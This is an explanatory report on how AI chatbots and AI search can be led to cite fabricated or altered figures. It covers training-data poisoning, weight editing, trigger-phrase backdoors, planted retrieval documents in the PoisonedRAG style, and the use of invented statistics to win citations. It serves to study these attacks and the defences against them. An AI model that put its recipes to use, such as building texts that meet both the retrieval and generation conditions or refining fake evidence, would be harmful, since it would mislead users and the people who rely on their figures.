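# How AI systems can be manipulated to present fabricated or altered data as credible, and what this does to user trust

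## How a false figure can reach an AI answer

Manipulating AI answers means tampering with an AI system's training data, source material or instructions so that it presents invented or altered data as credible. The systems discussed here are chatbots and AI search services such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. When a user asks for a statistic, these systems often return a sentence containing a number, with a link beside it. The number can be false even when the software works as its makers intended.

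With older search engines, users got a ranked list of links, opened a few and compared them. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that AI search fetches the pages, filters them and picks the citations before the user sees any source. A bad source can therefore get through this selection without the user seeing it happen.

### From a question to a cited answer

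Suppose a company that sells chatbots adds a page to its website claiming that 62% of small firms in Portugal use chatbots, although no survey produced that figure. A few weeks later, a consultant preparing a talk asks an AI search service how many small Portuguese firms use chatbots.

Developers train a model on text from a wide range of public sources, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word. Further training, on answers that people have written or ranked, turns it into an assistant. Nobody can read all the material. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one size of large model. It warns that poisoned data, meaning false material placed where an AI system will learn from it or read it, may be very hard to find in a large collection. Developers can filter the text and compare a file's digital fingerprint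 with the one its publisher posted. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody swapped the file, but it doesn't reveal false sentences in the original. In the consultant's case, the model finished its training before the page existed, so the 62% has to come in through search.

Before the consultant's question, the model also receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot's operator gives it and that users normally do not see. The system prompt sets the chatbot's job and tone, and it could also favour one source over another. The user has no way to check it. The question, the web pages and any saved notes follow in the same text. NIST traces many security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which means that a sentence on a web page can work as a command. In prompt injection, a model takes text in a page, file or link as an instruction,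 though its user did not write it. The chatbot company's page contains a false number but no such instruction.

The system then either searches the web or answers from its training alone, in which case the new page cannot affect the answer. ChatGPT may search by itself when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Answers without a search are fairly common. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet for 90 days. They used a small ChatGPT model through the developer interface, and 31% of its answers had no citation.

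In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches for documents, reads them, and then writes its answer from them. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) traces this approach to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2020. Retrieval, the search and reading step, gives the system information from after its training ended, along with sources to cite.

The search engine rarely receives the user's own words. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the data stream behind 1,600 answers from ChatGPT 5.5 in its fast mode. The model reworded the question every time and averaged about one and a half queries per answer. A slower "thinking" version, ChatGPT 5.4, averaged nearly twelve queries over about three rounds, and its searches narrowed in later rounds. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step, called "query fan-out", in which the model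 sends out several related searches at once. For the consultant, the query might be something like "chatbot adoption small business Portugal". Nothing at this stage checks whether the figure exists. If the subject is a data void, meaning that little or no reliable material exists on it, the only page with a percentage may be the false one.

The search then returns candidate pages. To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be in Google's index and eligible for a snippet. Google states that its ranking systems favour high-quality content and that other systems block spam. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports, from documentation Google published in November 2026, that Google first examines the ranked results for relevance to the query, then passes snippets from them to the model. The signals at this stage include topic, freshness and quality.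 A new, well-presented page about chatbots in Portugal can do well on all three even if its figure is made up.

Retrieval is the step that matters most for the rest of the chain. When Chen and Koudas put their questions to ChatGPT's model again and logged its searches, all 22,315 web addresses it cited came from its own search results. For an average question, it consulted 26 pages and cited 3. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages and between 6 and 7 cited pages for ChatGPT 5.5, but their looser definition of "cited" includes supporting pages that the user may not see.

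The pages a model retrieves also change from one attempt to the next. Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5% of the pages ChatGPT 5.5 retrieved over 20 repeats of a given question appeared only once. The consultant may get the 62% figure, while a colleague who types the same question the next day gets something else. An ordinary Google search might not show them what the model had read, either. In Chen and Koudas' test, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, even when the search used the model's own queries.

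When the model then writes its answer, if the vendor's page is the only source with a figure for small Portuguese firms, it is likely to write "about 62% of small firms in Portugal use chatbots" and can easily omit that the figure comes from a company selling chatbots. Which sources the model uses also depends partly on factors unrelated to reliability. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders and found that it cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's Gemini model showed no such effect.

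The system then adds citations. Schwartz reports that Google calls this step "corroboration", in which the model links to pages that support the information in its answer. The supporting page can be the same page the figure came from, rather than the second, independent source that the word would suggest in a newsroom. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* also covers how the company checks that responses and links are accurate, but a check of the answer against the vendor's page would find a match. A cited page can also fail to support the answer, because a model can write from what it learned in training and cite what it found in search. In Chen and Koudas' data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of a brand that the user had not named had no cited page that named the brand.

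OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. It advises users to open the source, check whether it supports the answer, check its date, and consult an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Suppose the consultant opens the link. The page gives 62% and is recent, so it passes the first two checks. Only consulting an authoritative source would reveal the problem, because Portugal's statistical office would have no such figure. She puts 62% on a slide. If a trade magazine picks it up from her talk, this begins a process called citation laundering, in which a baseless figure looks more credible each time a more respectable source repeats it.

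Some chatbots also keep notes between conversations. OpenAI says that when memory is on, ChatGPT may use relevant saved memories to rewrite a search query. In its example, a request for nearby restaurants from a vegan in San Francisco becomes a search for vegan restaurants there. A note that the consultant is writing about the high rate of chatbot use among Portuguese firms could skew next month's searches in the same way. Because notes are chosen for relevance, a false one can still be used.

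### Fabricated, altered and hallucinated figures

The consultant would see the same sentence on her screen under three quite different histories.

The 62% in the history above is a fabricated figure, meaning a number presented as measured when no one measured it. It is fabricated whether a person typed it or told a language model to make it up.

Suppose instead that the statistical office had run a survey and found 26%. Someone copies the office's table and changes that one cell to 62, but leaves the title, sample size and footnotes alone. This is an altered figure, a real number or dataset that someone has changed while keeping its genuine context. It is harder to spot than an invented figure because nearly everything a careful reader would check is true.

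A model can also write a figure, such as 62%, when no page anywhere gives one. This is a hallucination, a falsehood that a model produces without anyone tampering. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes hallucinations to the way models generate the next likely word from statistical patterns in their training data, which can produce a likely but false percentage.

A person invents a fabricated figure or changes an altered one, whereas a model can hallucinate a figure without anyone manipulating it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading content regardless of intent, which covers all three cases, but hallucinated and planted figures need different remedies. Retrieval can reduce hallucination because it gives the model real text to work from. It does not by itself protect against a planted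 page, because a model that follows its sources faithfully will repeat the planted number.

A user who traces a false figure to its source can often tell whether it was hallucinated, fabricated or altered. If the AI hallucinated the figure, the cited page usually does not contain it or does not exist. If someone fabricated it, the cited page does contain it, but the survey behind it does not exist. If someone altered a real figure, the user can detect the change only by comparing it with the original.

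It can be hard to separate hallucinations from errors that a model takes from a false source. Shao describes how Google's AI Overview in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers as fact, and counts this as a hallucination because Google did not mean to mislead anyone. But a person had made up the story, and the model only repeated it. A hallucinated number can also become a sourced one if somebody copies it onto a website and another model later retrieves the page.

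### Where a manipulator can get in

NIST sorts attackers of text-generating systems by what they control: part of the training data, the model itself, the outside resources the model reads while it works, or only the queries they send. The table breaks these down by place and adds saved memory.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text developers collect; people who supply examples or ratings for later training | Publishing or changing material before the developer gathers it |
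| Weights (the stored numbers that hold what a model has learned) | The developer; anyone who downloads an openly released model; customers of a service that lets them train a model further | A copy of the weights or a fine-tuning account, and then people who use the changed model |
| Instructions | The operator, through the system prompt; the user, through the question; outsiders, through prompt injection | Control of the chatbot's settings, an ordinary account, or text that the model will read |
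| Saved memory | The account holder; possibly an outsider whose text leads the chatbot to save a note | Use of the account, or a page, file or link that the user brings into a conversation |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish online | A website or an account on a public platform, and a page that the search then finds |
| Datasets | The publisher; anyone who can edit the file or offer a copy of it | Permission to change the file, or a copy that the system opens in place of the original |

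The attacks in these rows differ in how long they take and how far they spread. False training text has no effect until the next model is trained on it, but it can then affect everyone who uses that model, and there is no source page for them to open. A doctored system prompt works immediately but affects only one chatbot. Falsified datasets matter most for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search and code to carry out a task in many steps, because an agent may compute a result from a file that no person ever opens.

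Web pages are the easiest route for a manipulator. The publisher in Liu and colleagues' experiments could register accounts on public platforms and post through the normal forms, but had no access to any search index, model or training set. Within seven days, its posts had led 8 of 10 AI search services to cite a concept the researchers had made up.

### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust is a user's readiness to rely on an answer without checking it. Trustworthiness is how far the answer and the system behind it deserve that reliance. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the answer's reliability, so a user relies on sound figures and checks doubtful ones.

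Users can calibrate their trust only if they can see some difference between reliable and unreliable answers, and a manipulated figure removes that difference. Shao notes that users tend to base their trust in AI on fluency, tone and an air of authority, and often overlook accuracy when nobody corrects the answer. The AI would present the consultant's 62% as confidently as the true figure from the statistical office, with the same kind of link.

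## False data in training sets and model weights, from 2023

Work on this route goes back to 2023, when Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could tamper with the public pages developers use for training. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Later researchers tested whether false training text changes a model's answers, and how much false text is needed. Others changed the finished model instead of its training text.

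### How a model comes to hold a falsehood

A model's knowledge is spread across its weights, not stored in a list of facts that someone could read through and correct. The weights turn the beginning of a sentence into a probability for each possible next word. After "the atomic number of gold is", a well-trained model gives 79 a high probability. If the training text often gives 78 instead, training shifts the weights to make 78 more likely, with no check on which number is right.

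Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measure the shift by comparing the two answers:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

If the model gives 79 a probability of 0.8 and 78 a probability of 0.1, the difference between their log probabilities is log 8, or about 2.1. A negative difference means that the model gives the false answer a higher probability. Churina and colleagues call this preference a "belief". Other researchers also use the word to describe a model's behavior, without assuming that the model has convictions.

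### Editing the weights

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false medical facts by editing finished models. Hospitals have a reason to use openly released models, because running them on site keeps patient records private. Research groups also download such models, adapt them and upload the results for others, so an edited copy could spread.

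The edit works because parts of a language model behave roughly like a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the "key", represents a subject such as insulin. Multiplying k by a table of weights W gives another list v, the "value", which carries what the model associates with that subject (Wk = v). Han and colleagues changed W so that the key for insulin produced a value for treating low blood sugar, when insulin treats high blood sugar. Other keys still produced nearly the same values. The edits changed about 1.1% of the weights.

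The researchers tried this with 1,025 medical facts on four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters (another word for weights). The false completion became much more probable and the true one less probable, even when they reworded the question. When they planted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3's answers differed from the unedited model's 36% of the time. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, did not change, so the edits would not have shown up in a routine quality check. In one of the paper's examples, an edited model could give a maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) that damages the liver, instead of the normal 4,000 mg.

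In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues got much weaker results from a newer editing method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. One planted falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A model that had absorbed this would use 450 when writing software for a smart oven, and would allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The edited models often picked up one part of the false story but failed to apply the rest. Han and colleagues had used an easier test of how far a falsehood spread, checking whether the model's text resembled the false statement. A shallow edit may still be enough for someone who only wants one wrong dose in one answer.

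### Poisoning the training text

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of false training text in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they started with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical falsehoods and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with these. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had left alone.

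When the team then lowered the share of misinformation in the training data to 0.001%, over 7% of answers still contained incorrect information. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that level. Rewording the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not fix the models.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that the team used. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an overall score, and few of its questions are likely to touch on any particular falsehood. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false capital cities and another on the true ones, then gave both a general test of 14,042 questions. The scores differed by 0.31 percentage points, which could easily be chance. *Exposing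 Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, also found that standard metrics barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares its claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a vetted network of facts that might link a drug to the disease it treats, for example. If an answer recommended insulin for low blood sugar, the program would find no such link and could flag the claim. NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of harmful items, a measure called sensitivity, which does not count false alarms on correct statements.

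The check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware, but it depends on someone having already recorded the relevant fact. It is therefore better suited to claims about drugs and diseases than to survey results. A biomedical graph has no entry for chatbot use among small Portuguese firms, so it could not have flagged the consultant's 62% figure.

### How many false documents it takes

Alber and colleagues estimated the cost of attacking a larger model by keeping the proportion of false text the same. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so making 0.001% of them false would take 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. A language model could write these for under $100. The estimate doesn't include the cost of getting the articles into Meta's training data. Because it assumes a fixed proportion, it also implies that poisoning gets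 harder as training sets grow.

Souly and colleagues found that, for one kind of attack, the proportion of poisoned documents in the training text hardly matters. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for the attack to work at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack may still have worked because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

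The attack was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone can plant a specific false statistic as easily. Little or no correct text contradicts what a model learns to produce after an unusual trigger phrase, whereas every page that gives the true unemployment rate contradicts a false one. Ordinary users are also unlikely to type the trigger, and nobody would mistake gibberish for data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the language from English to German, which also needed a trigger. They did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

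Churina and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of a false figure, because the training text contained conflicting true and false statements. They further trained Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters on 52 subjects and varied the share of false statements. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half were false, and passed 55% when 90% or more were false.

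This suggests that a false figure would be hard to plant where thousands of pages report the correct one, and easier to plant in a data void. But in these experiments, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones when both received the same share of false text, so obscure facts are not always the easiest to overwrite.

### Planted facts in larger models

Slocum and colleagues planted specific falsehoods in Llama 3.3, the same 70-billion-parameter model that had resisted their edits, by training it on enough false documents. For each falsehood, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The models used most of the 24 falsehoods in related tasks and continued to affirm them through four rounds of argument with another model.

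Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An invented survey result would probably be easier to plant because it doesn't contradict basic science. However, Slocum and colleagues controlled the whole training run, whereas a stranger posting on the web could not make half of a model's training documents support one claim.

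Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether planted false facts affect decisions that depend on them. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. On direct questions, the models favoured the wrong capital 96–100% of the time. They then had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and applied a fixed rule to the answers to select one of eight cities. This process selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after training on true statements.

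Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used a real statistic that people had distorted. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on such posts, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

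As training continued, the models gave the exact number even less often. When the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the replies were still too high. The researchers checked each one against thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24, and the number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts account for only part of this, since models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong.

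This method is unreliable for a manipulator who wants a particular statistic quoted, because the story of mass arson outlasted the number. That also makes the damage harder to find, since a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

Retraining a model on true statements may not undo the harm. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the retrained models chose the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but picked the right city in the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models given the same retraining picked the right city 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the original false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

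In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used documents about ten thousand false facts to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept any claim in a marked part of its instructions. On simple questions about new false facts, the model then answered as if they were its own knowledge 86% of the time, up from 9%. Some answers cited invented authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger wanted such a model for safety tests, but the operator of a chatbot built on one could change the falsehood without retraining the model.

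These studies show that training can plant a specific false fact, with no trigger, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But they all used high concentrations of false data. The bushfire posts, for instance, made up 1.76% of the text in a short extra round of training. None measures how many web pages it would take to plant one false statistic in a commercial model trained from scratch.

### Delay, dilution and lack of control

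False training text has to wait for the next model, and most of it may never reach a training set at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of simulated false comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

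0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automated software. The estimate is based on one openly published filtering system, and commercial developers may filter differently. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so plausible falsehoods are more likely than gibberish to survive this step.

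Later training can weaken the effect of planted data. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model favoured the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training, that gap fell to 2.6 points, but the smallest model still had a gap of 7.4 points. Developers cannot count on the effect fading, because these models are tiny by current standards and Alber and colleagues found that instruction training did not fix their poisoned medical models.

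An attacker also has little control over which questions produce the false answer. In the bushfire experiment, 13 of the 15 false answers came from prompts that did not mention arson. Three training runs on the same posts produced 5, 2 and 8 false answers out of 12 each. A figure learned in training has no source page, so it may lack the citation that would make it look well sourced.

### Checking a model file

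Editing a model's weights avoids the delay and dilution involved in planting false data in a training set, but it affects only people who use the edited copy. Han and colleagues suggest that people who download a model compare its hash, a digital fingerprint, with that of the official release. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the comparison would expose an edit that no benchmark detects. The official hash has to come from the developer, because anyone who posts an altered model can also post its hash.

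The comparison is less useful for the many adapted versions of open models, whose weights are supposed to differ from the original. For these, Han and colleagues propose a permanent record of every change, automated medical tests that each update must pass, and approval by users with clinical backgrounds. They acknowledge that such measures have not been tested on a large scale. The automated tests could also miss a planted fact, as the benchmarks did in the study by Alber's team.

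As with data files, a matching hash does not rule out false training text, and people who use a chatbot through a website have no file to check. Developers would have to catch false material before training. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text, being more suspicious of pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added.

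## Planted documents and why models believe them, from 2023

False text on a page that an AI system reads while answering avoids most of the delay and dilution that weaken false text in training data. The page can affect answers as soon as a search finds it, and the system reads it alongside only the other pages from that search, perhaps two dozen. Its author can target a single question, and a false number on the page reaches the user with a link attached.

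Developers accept this exposure because a model needs retrieval to answer questions about anything newer than its training data. *RevPRAG* (2024) traces the first attacks on retrieval to 2023. Greshake and colleagues showed that a small amount of malicious text on a website could reach a model this way, and Zhong and colleagues wrote texts that a search would return for many questions. But even when a model retrieves and reads a planted text, it can still answer correctly.

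### Being found and being followed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted document has to achieve. In the systems they studied, a program called a retriever turns the question and every text in a database into lists of numbers. It scores each text by how closely its list matches the question's and passes the best few to the model. The attacker picks M questions, chooses a false answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, and adds a set of texts G to the database D. The aim is to choose G so as to maximise

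(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ ; E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ G) is the set of texts the retriever picks once the planted texts are in the database. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the attacker's false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer.

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions from this that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the retriever picks the planted text. The generation condition is that the model gives the false answer when it reads only the planted text, which makes that answer more likely when it reads other texts as well. The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

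Researchers tested 100 questions on each of three databases, which held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. For each question, they planted five short texts promoting a chosen false answer. PaLM 2, a Google model, gave that answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. With clean databases, PaLM 2 had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

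The attacker in these tests only needed to add text to the database. Depending on the database, that could mean editing Wikipedia, running a website or working for the company that owns the database. The attacker could not read the database, query the model or inspect the retriever. In a second version, the attacker could inspect the retriever, but this made little difference to the results.

The set-up favoured the attack, though. The system read five texts per question, and the researchers had planted five. In the smallest database, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model usually read almost nothing else. The 97% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model answers when it reads both true and false texts. The attacker also knew the exact question, whereas real users word their questions in many ways and ChatGPT rewords them again before it searches. Finally, a reply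 counted as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) relaxes the first of these assumptions. Its method plants a single document, written so that the model accepts it even when it contradicts the model's own knowledge. The method also works on questions that combine several facts, and it outperformed earlier attacks on six models.

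Zou and colleagues also tried texts that met only one of the conditions, or met one of them poorly. These are the results for the smallest database:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Questions that got the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Random-looking characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| A command to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
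| A false passage, with nothing added for the retriever | 48% | 69% |
| A text built for both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to invented statistics, because its texts were ordinary disinformation. They succeeded on 69% of questions here, 57% in the largest database and 100% in the third. Someone who writes a clear false article on the right subject can often succeed without knowing anything about retrievers. Two simple defences did not stop the full attack. One was rewording the question, and the other was screening out text with unusual perplexity, which fluent passages rarely have.

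The researchers could put anything into these databases. A live search engine ranks pages and blocks spam, so the retrieval condition is harder to meet there, as tests on live products in 2025 and 2026 showed. Even in live products, meeting the retrieval condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other one, since ChatGPT cites only some of the pages it retrieves. Jiang and colleagues found that pages that appeared more often in repeated searches were more likely to be cited.

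### What makes a model use a page

Website owners had their own reasons to study the second condition. In generative engine optimization (GEO), they write and place pages so that AI systems cite them. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023) and tested nine ways of editing a page. They wanted to help small publishers, who stood to lose visitors once AI answers replaced lists of links.

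For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They mainly measured a page's visibility by counting the words in the sentences that cite it, giving less weight to later sentences, and scaling the results so the five pages' shares add up to 100%.

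An unedited page had a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2% (31%), smoother prose to 24.7% (28%) and references to sources to 24.6% (27%). A more authoritative tone raised it by only 10%. Repeating keywords from the question, an old trick for ranking higher in search engines, cut it by 8%.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether robots should replace human workers. The original page said that robots had come to disrupt our work. The rewritten version added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Nothing in the original passage supported the number. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that the experiment did not strongly require added statistics to be true.

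A number helps partly because the model was told to use only the search results and to follow every sentence with a citation that fully supported it. A remark that robots are disrupting work gives the model little to cite, whereas "70% in the last decade" is short, specific and easy to attribute. References can help in a similar way. Another page, about Swiss chocolate, gained 132% when the rewrite credited its consumption figure to a survey by a named research group.

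Aggarwal and colleagues also suggest that such additions make a page more credible. Other evidence suggests that they help by making the page seem more relevant. Martinez describes ConflictingQA, a 2024 experiment on disputed questions, in which models strongly favoured text that addressed the question directly, often over text with scientific references or a neutral tone. If relevance is the explanation, a statistic helps because it looks like the answer, largely regardless of whether anyone measured it.

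Careful authors include figures, quotations and references so that readers can check them, but fabricators can include the same things because they attract citations. Inventing a survey is also much cheaper than running one. The chatbot company in the earlier example would have gained less by writing that "many" small Portuguese firms use chatbots than by writing that 62% do.

Low-ranked pages benefited most. When the researchers edited all five pages at once, adding statistics raised the visibility of the page that Google ranked fifth by 97.9% and lowered that of the top page by 20.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues welcomed this as a way for small sites to compete with large companies, but adding a made-up figure would help a new page just as much.

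However, the gains apply only to a page the model is already reading. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research on GEO keeps the set of retrieved documents fixed. Even the GEO study's test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, used uploaded files instead of pages Perplexity had found. In that test, adding statistics raised the weighted word share by only 9%, but raised a language model's score for the page's overall impression by 37%.

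Martinez breaks a page's chance of being cited into three factors:

P(cited) = P(the system searches) × P(page retrieved | search) × P(page cited | retrieved)

Suppose an AI system always searches, finds a particular page half the time, and cites it in 20% of those cases. The page then has a 10% chance of being cited. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 25% but the system now finds the page only 35% of the time, the overall chance falls to 8.75%. Something similar happened in SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents that included the search step. Edits to the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to be cited. In another benchmark, C-SEO Bench, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a significant improvement, and none of those was in question answering.

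So adding a few numbers will not necessarily lift a page by the "up to 40%" that marketers quote. But the pages in these tests competed with other relevant pages, and a page with a made-up percentage in a data void may have no such competition.

### Evidence written to convince a model

The GEO study measured how much of an answer a page could take up, but not whether the model would endorse a false statement or merely report it. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models false claims together with fabricated evidence.

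GPT-4.1 turned real news articles in eight subject areas, including health, sport and politics, into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, from plain contradictions of the facts to slight distortions of the original story. It then produced the evidence in three roles. A planner drafted three short comments that implied the claim was true, a reviewer assessed how authentic each one seemed, and a refiner rewrote it to remove the weak points. The reviewer and refiner repeated their work for up to five rounds.

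One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones and internet connections across Latin America. The planner first drafted a remark from someone surprised to learn that eclipses could do this. The reviewer flagged the missing source, and the next version credited the claim to a news report on a major television network. Over three rounds, the share of evidence that mentioned a date or time rose from 3.8% to 43.8%, and the share that named one of five well-known news organisations rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. The refiner added much the same signs of reliability that had attracted citations in the GEO study.

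Seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). They were GPT-5, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen-turbo with and without step-by-step reasoning. Wan and colleagues report that evidence from the third round raised these "belief scores" by 93% on average.

The 93% figure is the average relative rise in the score, not the share of claims the models accepted. On the subtlest claims, evidence raised GPT-5's average from 1.94 to 3.91, from disbelief to moderate belief. On the plainest falsehoods, it rose from 1.19 to 2.86, a larger relative increase but still below the midpoint. The percentage can also mislead when comparing models. GPT-5's scores rose by 119.6% and GPT-3.5's by about 90%, but with evidence GPT-5 still scored lower than GPT-3.5 at every level of difficulty.

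The planner's unrefined drafts barely changed the models' scores, and on the subtlest claims they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. A single round of refinement raised scores by 75%. Just one refined piece of evidence raised GPT-5's scores by 85%, so a manipulator may not need several pages that agree.

Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more susceptible to the subtlest claims, which it rated 4.05 with reasoning switched on and 3.36 with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build well on whatever premises they receive, and that a well-made fabrication supplies coherent ones. They also argue that larger models are more susceptible, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave higher scores than the 32-billion one. This argument is less convincing because the larger model was already more inclined to accept these claims without evidence, and the evidence raised its scores less.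 On the subtlest claims, its score rose from 2.56 to 3.85, while the smaller model's rose from 1.90 to 3.69.

The fabricated evidence also changed the models' advice. Wan and colleagues gave the models 800 requests for advice, with and without the evidence. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of cases and the larger Qwen2.5 in 37.6%, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once.

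The models arguably deserve less blame, because the researchers asked them to judge each claim on the evidence supplied and gave them no means of looking anything up. Two human experts, whom the researchers asked not to use search engines, rated 89.5% of a sample of the evidence as at least moderately credible. The experiment shows that both people and models can tell little from the text of a well-made fabrication.

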